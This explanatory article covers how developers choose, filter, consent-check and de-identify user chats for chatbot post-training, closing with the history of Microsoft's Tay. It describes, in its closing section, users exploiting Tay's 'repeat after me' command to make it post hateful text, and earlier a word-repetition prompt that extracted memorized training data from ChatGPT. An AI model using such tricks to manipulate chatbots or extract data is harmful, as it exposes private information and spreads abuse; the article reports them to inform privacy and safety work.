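# Choosing which real user conversations to use in post-training

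## How a conversation becomes training data

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training is further training that turns it into an assistant with chosen behaviour, using requests, answers and people's judgments of those answers. Companies that operate chatbots have all of this in their deployment logs, which record what users asked, how the model replied, which replies users rated and which messages the safety systems flagged.

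Developers train on only some of the user conversations they record. They don't have permission to use some of them, others would make the model worse, and there are far more than a training run can use. Which conversations are worth choosing depends on their purpose in training, because developers use the same chat in several quite different ways.

### The three steps of post-training

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with answers worth copying and trains the model to reproduce the answers. As in the original training on text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each position, and training lowers the loss, which is the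 negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The developer leaves the user's messages out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users.

Imitation needs somebody to produce a good answer first, and it never shows the model what to avoid. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the second step collects these choices, called preference data, and uses them to train a reward model. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number that scores an answer.

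The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is then

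L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the conversation so far, y_c is the answer the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected one higher. With equal scores, the model gives the person's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

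A thumbs-up in a chat window is a different kind of evidence, since the user saw one answer and compared it with nothing. For such single ratings developers train a classifier that estimates the probability p of receiving the rating, with a loss called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p) ]

The label s is 1 if the user gave the rating and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero. When the classifier predicts a thumbs-up with 90% confidence, the loss is 0.11 if the user gave one and 2.30 if not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this loss at Meta to predict which replies would receive a heart. The paper labeled every reply without a heart 0, so an answer that annoyed the user got the same label as one the user liked but forgot to rate.

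Another weakness of single ratings is that they reflect the topic and the user as well as the answer. In a comparison, both answers follow the same conversation, so a cheerful topic or a generous user affects both scores alike and cancels out of the difference between them. These effects remain in a single rating, so the classifier can lower its loss by learning which kinds of chat attract hearts, without learning much about what makes an answer good.

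The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Each signal only approximates what the developer wants, and a model trained too hard on it learns to give answers that score well without being good. To limit this, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

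### One conversation, five uses

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter of under 150 words to a landlord who is keeping a £900 deposit because of marks on a wall. The model writes 400 words and cites a housing law that does not exist. The tenant complains that the letter is too long and that they can't find the law. The second letter is 130 words, leaves out the law and makes the case well. The tenant gives it a thumbs-up, then writes, "If the money doesn't come, I know where he parks his car." A safety classifier flags that message as a possible threat.

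A developer might discard both letters and keep only the request. A newer model then writes a batch of new letters, a reward model scores them, and the best one goes into the fine-tuning set. Much of the public research on this method uses WildChat, which OpenAI describes as a million conversations from people who had free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their de-identified chats. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, kept the users' messages from WildChat and had one of Meta's Llama models write a new reply to each. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) likewise adds new responses but no new prompts.

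A user's request needs to be clear, realistic and still answerable to open a synthetic conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers heavily filtered WildChat prompts before using them to open newly generated conversations of up to 32 turns. Because many WildChat users had pasted in the same templates, the developers allowed at most three identical prompts from any one cluster. They also removed generated answers in which the model guessed at something that needed live data or a tool it did not have.

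The quality of the original answer hardly matters here, and a bad answer can be a reason to keep the prompt. The tenant's chat shows that the current model ignores word limits and invents laws, which is more useful to know than which requests it already handles well. The complaint is useful too. Jin and colleagues asked a model to revise failed answers using what the user had said, then trained on each pair, with the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. They dropped any revision that scored lower than the original.

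In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained the model on the failed answer itself, without the rewrite. They compared the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer before and after it has seen the user's next message. Once the model has read that nobody can find the law cited in the letter, the tokens that name the law should become less likely, and training lowers their probability. Training also raises the probability of tokens that the complaint makes more likely.

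Imitation, by contrast, requires the answer itself to be good. Of the two letters in the same chat, only the second would qualify. Lambert describes two common ways to handle a conversation with several turns, which are to compute the loss on only the assistant's last reply or on every reply. Computing it on every reply would teach the new model to cite the imaginary law. Another drawback of logged answers is that they come from the model the company is trying to improve on. Imitation is also a weak way to learn, even from good answers. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the preferred answers from their pairs, it did worse than a model trained on both answers in each pair. They attributed this to the lack of examples of what not to do.

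The thumbs-up can serve as a label, with s = 1 for the second letter. A rating like this is usable only if it is sincere and the chat is kept exactly as it was, because the thumbs-up applies to the letter the tenant read and not to a regenerated one. The rated answer doesn't have to be good, since training the classifier requires low-rated answers as much as high-rated ones. Only the second letter came after a complaint, so the two letters answer different conversations and are not a ready-made Bradley-Terry pair.

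To train a safety classifier, the developer needs the message about the car, enough context to interpret it, and a reliable verdict on whether it was a threat or bluster. The two letters are almost irrelevant for this purpose. Either verdict is useful, because the classifier also has to learn to recognize false alarms. Without a check on the original flag, the classifier would learn to repeat the mistakes of the system that raised it.

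A separate permission can also cover the use of flagged chats to train safety models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on conversations that users had neither reported nor volunteered, except that the company could use flagged chats to train models for its Trust and Safety team. Newer wording quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas lets the company use flagged chats to improve its detection of harmful content even after a user has opted out of training.

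Finally, the developer can hold the whole chat back as a test instead of training on it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a recent conversation, removing the old model's answer and having the candidate model answer from the same point. A tester could use the tenant's chat to learn whether the new model keeps to 150 words, whether it invents a law, and how it responds to the remark about the car. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. Its forecasts of how often a released model would misbehave in various ways were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

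A test set should resemble the conversations the next model will handle, including the dull and unpleasant ones. Filtering those out, as a developer might to clean a training set, would make the test misleading. Test conversations must also stay out of training, or the test will measure memorization, so a developer has to set them aside before choosing conversations for other uses.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

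The most fully described production system of this kind is Meta's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents the models behind the company's AI characters, invented personalities that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, and built 15 versions in a little more than a year. It tested seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight afterwards.

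For each version, the team collected users' conversations with the current model and filtered them for privacy and safety. It then removed near-duplicates and drew a sample under rules that, among other things, kept popular characters from dominating. Paid annotators read the sampled chats or held new ones with the characters. They chose the more engaging of two replies, rewrote poor ones, and marked replies that refused a harmless request or used a stock phrase.

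The main reward model learned from their choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Smaller classifiers, trained on users' own behaviour with binary cross-entropy, predicted outcomes such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting.

The training followed the three steps, with some additions. For each prompt from user traffic, a model wrote several candidate replies, and the highest-scoring one entered the fine-tuning set if its score passed a fixed threshold. Some candidates came from 405-billion-parameter models that Meta never deployed to users, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the product could learn from replies better than its own. The team also mixed in safety examples and the data originally used to train Llama 3.1. They used a short round of DPO for urgent fixes and finished with reinforcement learning, for which recent prompts worked better than old ones.

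The team then tested candidate models offline on conversations it had kept out of the training data. Models that passed went into a seven-day A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the outcomes. The next round started from users' chats with the winning model.

Meta did all this to increase engagement. It measured breadth, roughly the share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, and depth, the average amount of activity among active users. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight released versions, all except version 12, as gains over the model then in use. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Several of the smaller changes have margins of error that include zero, and the researchers do not attribute the longer-term growth in engagement to the models alone.

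Engagement doesn't reliably indicate helpfulness. A tenant who gets the right letter on the first attempt leaves without sending another message. One of Meta's classifiers would count that as a failure, because it predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes. A user who comes back every evening may be enjoying a good companion or may have trouble stopping, and measures of engagement breadth and depth can't distinguish the two.

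Some useful qualities improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But general ability declined, with version 7 scoring 50.5% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama baseline, and 66.6% on a basic programming test, compared with 86.0%. By version 14 the mathematics score had risen to 58.7%, while the programming score had dropped to 55.8%. Meta accepted this for a social chat product, but a developer who copied the loop for a general assistant would need to change what it rewards.

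### Real users and paid annotators

CharacterFlywheel draws on both users and annotators, and researchers disagree about how far one can replace the other. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, so a model that learns from them learns what researchers think users want. Annotators also don't need to use the responses they judge, such as a letter about a deposit whose tone they can assess but which they won't have to send.

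Real conversations also include requests that nobody planned for. Jin and colleagues took 500 requests each from WildChat and two well-known annotated collections, and measured how much the requests in each set differed in meaning. WildChat scored 0.865, slightly above one collection (0.848) and well above the other (0.751). They also found that in about 27% of WildChat's user messages, the user tried a request again and indicated, explicitly or implicitly, what was wrong with the model's last answer. These messages record the model's current failures, and new ones accumulate without anyone having to design them.

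Such records can replace annotation, at least in experiments. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of user feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model on them without preference pairs. The model matched or beat conventional reward models and improved as the number of different users grew. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations without labels. Qwen3-8B won 51.9% of its comparisons on a standard test of chat quality after training, up from 49.3%, and did no worse on the other tests. A smaller model gained more on the same test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their data raw, though it came from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had already curated.

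That curation may matter a good deal. Users write careless prompts, contradict their earlier requests, and sometimes push the model towards harm. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on rewritten answers, it gained 2.5 points on their test with real users' requests without quality filtering and 23.4 points with it. The filter was itself built on reward models, so the experiment does not show that users' conversations are enough without some other source of judgment.

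Developers can control how annotators judge answers. They know what instructions the annotators had, can show them two answers to the same prompt, and can ask several people about the same pair. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines almost unchanged for months, and as new batches of judgments came in, the reward model's accuracy on one set of annotators' choices rose from 65% to 75%. They made annotators' preferences the main reward because the signals from users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

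Paid annotators' judgments are also noisy, even with clear instructions, when the question is a matter of taste. When three annotators judged the same pairs of replies for engagement, a trained reward model correctly predicted the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained model. On pairs where all three agreed, the figures were 71% and 67%.

Both Meta teams drew many of their prompts from user traffic, but they relied mainly on annotators to judge quality and gave less weight to users' own reactions. Han and colleagues added predicted hearts to the reward with a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness as judged by annotators.

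## Deciding which conversations may be used: consent, privacy and company policies

A developer has permission to train on only some of its users' conversations, depending mainly on the type of account, the user's settings and whether the user sent feedback. If the tenant with the disputed deposit wrote from a personal ChatGPT account and never changed its settings, OpenAI may train on the whole exchange. If the tenant used an employer's ChatGPT Enterprise account, OpenAI does not train on the exchange unless the employer agrees to share data.

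Companies publish these rules on privacy and help pages, which they revise often. The most detailed are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's privacy FAQ for its Copilot chatbot. Outsiders supply some details about the other developers. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, looked into Meta's opt-out in November 2025, and Windows Central's *Meta, Facebook, and Instagram AI is coming for EU data* covers Meta's rule on minors. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a post by the blogger cncsmonster, quotes the terms of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An API lets other companies build a model into their own software.

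| Developer and date | Default for consumer accounts | Opt-out and its limits | Does a rating override it? | Business and API accounts | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Aug–Nov 2026 | Training on | New chats only; separate settings for voice and coding environments | Yes, for the whole conversation | Off unless the organization opts in | A parent may control the setting on a linked teen account |
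| Anthropic, Aug 2025–Aug 2026 | User makes a choice at sign-up | Covers old and new chats, but not training already under way | Yes, for the whole conversation | Off, except for feedback that users submit | Service is for adults |
| Google, May 2026 | On for adults (March 2025) | Future chats only; new chats also stay out of the user's history | Yes, with up to 24 hours of chats | Off for work accounts (April 2025) | Off unless the user turns it on (March 2025) |
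| Meta, 2025 | On | None for people who use the chatbot, according to PolitiFact | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded, according to Windows Central |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025–Aug 2026 | On for signed-in adults, except in six countries | Future chats only | Unclear | Work and school accounts excluded | Excluded when signed in |
| xAI, Nov 2026 | On | Available to logged-in users, in the clause ConductAtlas quotes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
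| DeepSeek, undated terms | On | A switch in the settings | Unclear | cncsmonster found no promise to exclude API data | Asked to read the terms with a guardian |

Opt-outs with the same name can cover different things. In December 2025 Microsoft told Copilot users that opting out would exclude their past, present and future conversations. By August 2026 it promised to exclude only future ones. Anthropic's opt-out also withdraws earlier chats from future training. When users turn off Google's switch, Keep Activity, their new chats no longer appear in their saved history, and they lose access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace. Previously saved chats remain until the user or Google's automatic deletion removes them. Turning the switch off also doesn't stop Google from using chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

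OpenAI lets users keep their history while opting out of having their conversations used to improve its models. However, it may still use conversations from personal accounts for this purpose during sessions in its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude temporary or incognito chats from model improvement. If a user saves a temporary OpenAI chat, the account's normal settings then apply to it.

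Sending a rating can also undo an opt-out. OpenAI warns users who have opted out that it may train on an entire conversation if they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tenant's rating of the second letter would therefore let OpenAI train on the first letter and the landlord's details too, and probably on the later remark about the car. Google collects the feedback and its context, including the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any uploads or data from connected apps in them. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, but removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine it with the user's other chats.

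The companies disclose this, but someone who clicks an icon to say thanks may not think of it as permission to train on the conversation. A developer could remove the doubt by asking opted-out users for permission when they send a rating.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Anthropic used to leave ordinary consumer chats out of training unless users volunteered or reported them. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, announced on August 28, 2025, users of its Free, Pro and Max plans had to decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users chose at sign-up, while existing users saw a pop-up window and had until October 8 to choose. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

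The choice also determined how long Anthropic kept the data. The period rose from 30 days to five years for users who agreed and stayed at 30 days for those who refused. Anthropic said it wanted to improve its models and detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms on harmless conversations.

The new permission applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as usable data, so a user who asked a single follow-up question in an old chat might make months of earlier messages available for training.

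Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy allowed training unless the user disabled the setting. Both descriptions have some basis. Existing users had to respond, which is more than most companies ask, but the switch in the pop-up was already on, so a user who clicked "Accept" without reading further agreed to training.

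### Coding assistants in 2026

The largest change in 2026 among these companies affected programmers. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, runs a coding assistant also called Copilot. On March 25, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that the company would train on data from its individual plans starting April 24 unless users opted out. Business and Enterprise plans were not affected, and earlier opt-outs from data collection for product improvement stayed in effect.

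Besides chat messages, GitHub said it may collect the code around the cursor, file names, project structure, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the suggestions that a programmer accepted or modified. Modified suggestions are especially useful for training because they pair the model's attempt with a person's correction, like the rewritten replies that Meta paid annotators to produce.

When a programmer uses Copilot on a private project, the assistant has to process some of the code, and GitHub may train on that code. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. It also excludes repositories that enterprises own, but a freelancer with a personal plan could still expose the code of a small client that has no enterprise account and has never seen the setting.

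Data from other coding tools needs similar care. Anthropic's 2025 policy change covers Claude Code when people use it through a consumer account. OpenAI has a separate setting that controls whether it trains on additional context from the environments where Codex, its coding agent, works. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting.

### Who keeps and reads the chats

A company may store a chat without having permission to train on it. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires business customers to accept 30 days of storage when they use its most capable models, including customers whose other work Anthropic does not store. Anthropic says it needs the storage for safety, because some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work, and it can see this pattern only by examining many requests together.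 Under the new rule, Anthropic still does not train on business customers' data by default.

When a company trains on chats, people may read some of them first. At Google, reviewers assess whether responses are inaccurate, low-quality or harmful, and suggest better ones for training. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and contractors to read conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. xAI's *Terms of Service* from February 2025 cover review by staff, and its *Consumer FAQs* cover retention.

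| Developer and date | Retention | Human review | Removal of personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Aug–Dec 2026 | Deleted chats go within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | For abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Takes steps to reduce personal information in training data |
| Anthropic, Aug 2025–Aug 2026 | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off | For business users of its strongest models, approved reviewers only, with every access logged | Removes the user ID; filters or obscures sensitive data |
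| Google, May 2026 | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years after review | A subset of chats; continues for safety and feedback after an opt-out | Disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers receive them |
| Meta, undated | Unclear | Contractors read chats (Aug 2025) | De-identifies certain data |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | 18 months by default | Some chats, with no opt-out | Removes names, contact details and account identifiers; blurs faces |
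| xAI, 2025–2026 | Private chats go within 30 days, according to xAI | A limited number of authorized staff | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, undated terms | Unclear | Unclear | Promises strict, irreversible de-identification |

Review may be less private in practice than these rules suggest. In Fortune, Smith (2025) described Business Insider's interviews with four contractors who reviewed conversations for Meta. The contractors had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said such unredacted details were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Four interviews are too few to establish how often this happens.

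### What companies rarely disclose

Companies publish policies on which chats are eligible for training, but they disclose much less about which eligible chats they select. If a policy makes 100 million conversations eligible, the company might train on all of them or on 10,000, and a user could not tell which from the policy. Companies also rarely disclose how they sample chats, what score a chat must reach to pass their filters, or how much weight they give user data relative to paid annotation and synthetic examples.

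Meta, for instance, names people's interactions with its AI as a source of training data, along with public posts, licensed material and synthetic data. It says it removes duplicates and low-quality content, and it puts the total at trillions of tokens, but it doesn't give the share that comes from conversations. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report Anthropic published with those models in May 2025, also lists data from users who had opted in, without giving an amount.

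In its transparency index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks developers to name the five largest sources of usage data they draw on from their own products. xAI scored zero on that question in the center's *xAI Transparency Report* of December 2025. xAI's policy allowed it to use prompts, files and answers, but that permission does not show how much it took from each source. Research papers such as Meta's CharacterFlywheel give more detail about filters and sampling, though they cover only particular products and experiments.

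Privacy policies at least show what companies reserve the right to do. In a 2025 study at Stanford, King, Klyman and colleagues compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using questions based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers read policies but did not inspect training data, so they could not confirm what the companies actually used. A company may use less than its policy permits, or apply limits that the policy's vague wording leaves unclear.

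### Removing personal details

Before training on a chat, developers usually try to de-identify it by removing the information that connects it to a person. This typically takes several steps, though companies seldom publish their full procedure.

The developer first separates the conversation from the account by deleting the user's name, email address and ID number. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company does this automatically before it uses a chat. The developer then removes other data recorded with the conversation, such as the time and place, or makes it less precise. Google, for example, converts a user's location into a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with the chat.

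The text itself is harder to clean. Pattern-matching finds email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers, because they have regular formats. A language model or a smaller classifier then looks for names, addresses and other details that have no fixed format. The developer deletes what these tools find or replaces it with a label such as "[NAME]". Invented substitutes keep the text more natural, as long as each person keeps the same false name throughout. Finally, someone checks a sample for mistakes.

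Even a good detector misses many identifying details when it processes a large number of chats. Suppose it catches 99% of them and its mistakes are independent. The chance of missing at least one of n details is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 18% for a conversation with 20 details. In a million chats with one phone number each, about 10,000 phone numbers would remain.

A perfect detector of names and numbers would still fail on some chats, because ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Suppose the tenant had written:

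"I'm a vet in a small town, I rent my house, and my landlord says my son's wheelchair marked the wall."

A message can identify its writer even if it has no name, address or number for software to remove. Suppose a vet writes about a dispute with their landlord and mentions their town and their child's wheelchair. If the town has 50,000 adults and one in 2,000 is a vet, it has 25 vets. If a fifth of them rent, five remain. If one adult in a hundred has a child who uses a wheelchair, and the three facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit all three is 0.05. Anyone in the town who knows a vet with such a child can be nearly certain who wrote the message. They would also learn about the dispute with the landlord, who never agreed to any company's terms.

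A developer could also remove the job, the town and the wheelchair, but the answer may have been good because it took these details into account. The landlord's duties depend on where the house is, and the wheelchair might affect what counts as fair wear. Without these details, a careful letter can look like a strange response to a vague request, and the user's thumbs-up no longer applies to the text in the training set. De-identification is easier when the developer needs only a realistic prompt, since the developer can change the facts and generate a new answer to match.

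Separating a chat from its account can also weaken the user's control over it. When users clear their history, Google does not delete chats that outside reviewers have already examined, because it no longer connects those chats to an account. It keeps them for up to three years. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule has a similar exception for chats already de-identified and separated from the account.

### Why deletion does not undo training

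Deleting a chat removes the stored record, but it does not undo the changes that training on the chat has already made to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat will not enter future training, but that it stays in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

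The company can't simply find the tenant's chat in the weights and erase it. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to lower the loss. In its simplest form, the update is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · g_t(w_t)

Here w_t is the model's weights at step t, η is the size of the adjustment, and g_t is the batch's average gradient, calculated at the current weights. The tenant's chat contributes one part of a single average. Even if the developer had saved that part, adding it back at the end would not undo the chat's effect, because the chat changed the weights at step t and every later gradient depended on those changed weights.

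The exact way to remove a chat's influence from a trained model is to return to a copy saved before the chat entered training and repeat the later training without it. This takes a lot of computation for one deletion and is impractical for thousands of requests arriving on different days. Researchers have developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, which train the model to behave as if it had not seen certain data. These methods take less computation, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the data's influence.

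Most chats leave no recognizable trace, since the model mainly learns patterns that many examples share. Some text survives word for word. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues measured this by planting invented secrets in training data. They listed every possible value of a secret, ranked the values by how likely the trained model found each one, and defined exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

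A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum. If the number comes halfway down the list, its exposure is 1, and the model has revealed almost nothing. The researchers also trained a small model on real emails from the energy company Enron. They looked for ten credit card and social security numbers from those emails and recovered three in full from the model.

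Chatbots with far more training can also reproduce text. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched its training data. One successful prompt asked the model to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and began to produce memorized text. The experiment shows that post-training can hide memorized text without removing it. It does not show that ChatGPT revealed other users' chats, because these passages came from the model's original training on internet text.

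How a developer uses a chat in training affects the risk that the model will memorize it. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues compared several forms of post-training on one of Google's small Gemini models. The model was much less likely to memorize examples used for reward modeling and reinforcement learning than examples it learned to imitate directly through supervised fine-tuning. Training directly on preference pairs, with a method related to DPO, led to more memorization than using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Most examples the model memorized during supervised fine-tuning stayed memorized after reinforcement learning.

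The difference plausibly arises because imitation raises the probability of each token in the user's example, including a name or account number. With a reward model, the chatbot learns from scores given to its own answers and never copies the user's example. A developer would therefore do better to train the reward model on a sensitive but well-rated chat than to put its text in the fine-tuning set. However, the experiment tested code completion with a small model, so the size of the benefit may differ for conversations.

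### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes information about an identifiable person, which most chats with a personal account contain. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, the performance of a contract, or its own "legitimate interests". Consent has to be an active choice, but a company relying on legitimate interests can train on chats by default if people have a right to object. Google relies on legitimate interests when it uses chats to improve its models, and on consent when it uses recordings of users' voices.

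*Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes a three-part test for companies that rely on legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that people's rights do not outweigh it. For the tenant's chat, improving letters to landlords might satisfy the first part. The second is harder to satisfy if volunteers or invented requests would work equally well. For the third, a regulator would consider what users reasonably expect and how easily they can object. Health details and certain other sensitive information need an additional legal ground.

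The Board also said that a trained model may count as personal data, because not every model is anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer must show that people are very unlikely to be identifiable from it or to have their data extracted through queries. Experiments that recover memorized text are therefore directly relevant to a company's legal duties.

European disputes over Meta have tested how far companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training on EU adults' public posts and on people's interactions with Meta AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the privacy group NOYB had complained to regulators about Meta's AI training. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), told Facebook and Instagram users how to object. In May 2025,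 a court in Cologne refused to stop the training. The case was about public posts, so it does not settle whether a company may rely on the same argument for private conversations with a chatbot, where people can expect more confidentiality.

The law is less demanding in the United States, where no general federal privacy statute requires consent to train on chats. California gives residents the right to see and delete their data, and since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a broad summary of what they train on. Local rules also affect what companies do elsewhere. Microsoft does not train on Copilot conversations from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, and says it will expand training gradually so that it complies with local privacy laws.

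### Opt-in or opt-out

Companies defend training by default mainly by arguing that it gives them more varied data. Microsoft argued in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that real conversations would teach its models colloquial phrases and local references that other data lacks. Meta makes a similar case for storing voice recordings on its Quest headsets, saying that recordings from people who speak a regional dialect help its products understand others who speak it. People who use the improved model benefit even if they share nothing, so a system that relied on volunteers might collect too little data.

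GitHub offers some evidence that such data helps. After it began training on interactions from Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. The company gave no figures in its announcement, and the result is stronger evidence for the value of real interactions than for any particular consent default. Those employees are also a small group compared with Copilot's public users.

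One argument for opt-in is that many people never change a default, so users who haven't opted out may have agreed or may not know the setting exists. Forgetting to opt out is also harder to correct than forgetting to opt in, because a model may have already trained on a user's chats by the time they discover the setting. Chats also often contain information about other people, such as a landlord, patient or colleague, who were never asked for consent.

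Post-training probably doesn't need conversations from as many users as companies include by default. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved several small models with 14,000 conversations, and WildChat collected a million from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. If only 1% of a service's 300 million users opted in, it would have three million contributors. That might still be too few to find very rare failures or to cover languages with few speakers, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. A developer could ask for specific kinds of conversation and pay for them before making everyone's chats available by default.

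## Choosing between live learning and batch learning: Tay and later chatbots

After deciding which conversations it may use, a developer has to decide how soon to train the model on them. With live learning, incoming conversations change the model continually, without anyone reviewing each change first. With batch learning, the developer collects conversations, filters them, trains a new version offline and tests it before release. This cycle can take a few hours or most of a year. A shorter cycle keeps the training data closer to what the current model does and what its users now want, while a longer one leaves more time to find mistakes.

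The standard warning against live learning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted about 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much Tay learned from its users. Partly for that reason, the evidence supports narrower conclusions than the one people often draw, that a chatbot should never learn from its users.

### Tay's launch and withdrawal

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American and was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24. According to its information page, quoted by The Washington Times (2016), Microsoft built it from "relevant public data" and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

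Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes extensive filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests before the launch. Some of the filtering worked. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay had prepared answers on certain sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user trying to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark and Tay declining to comment.

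The same user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay posted the text that followed. A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used tweets and posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to reconstruct how people found this function. The first 4chan thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours its readers provoked the chatbot more or less at random and found no reliable way to control it. At 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan with a working example. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a picture and added a caption, which users abused by sending it pictures of Hitler.

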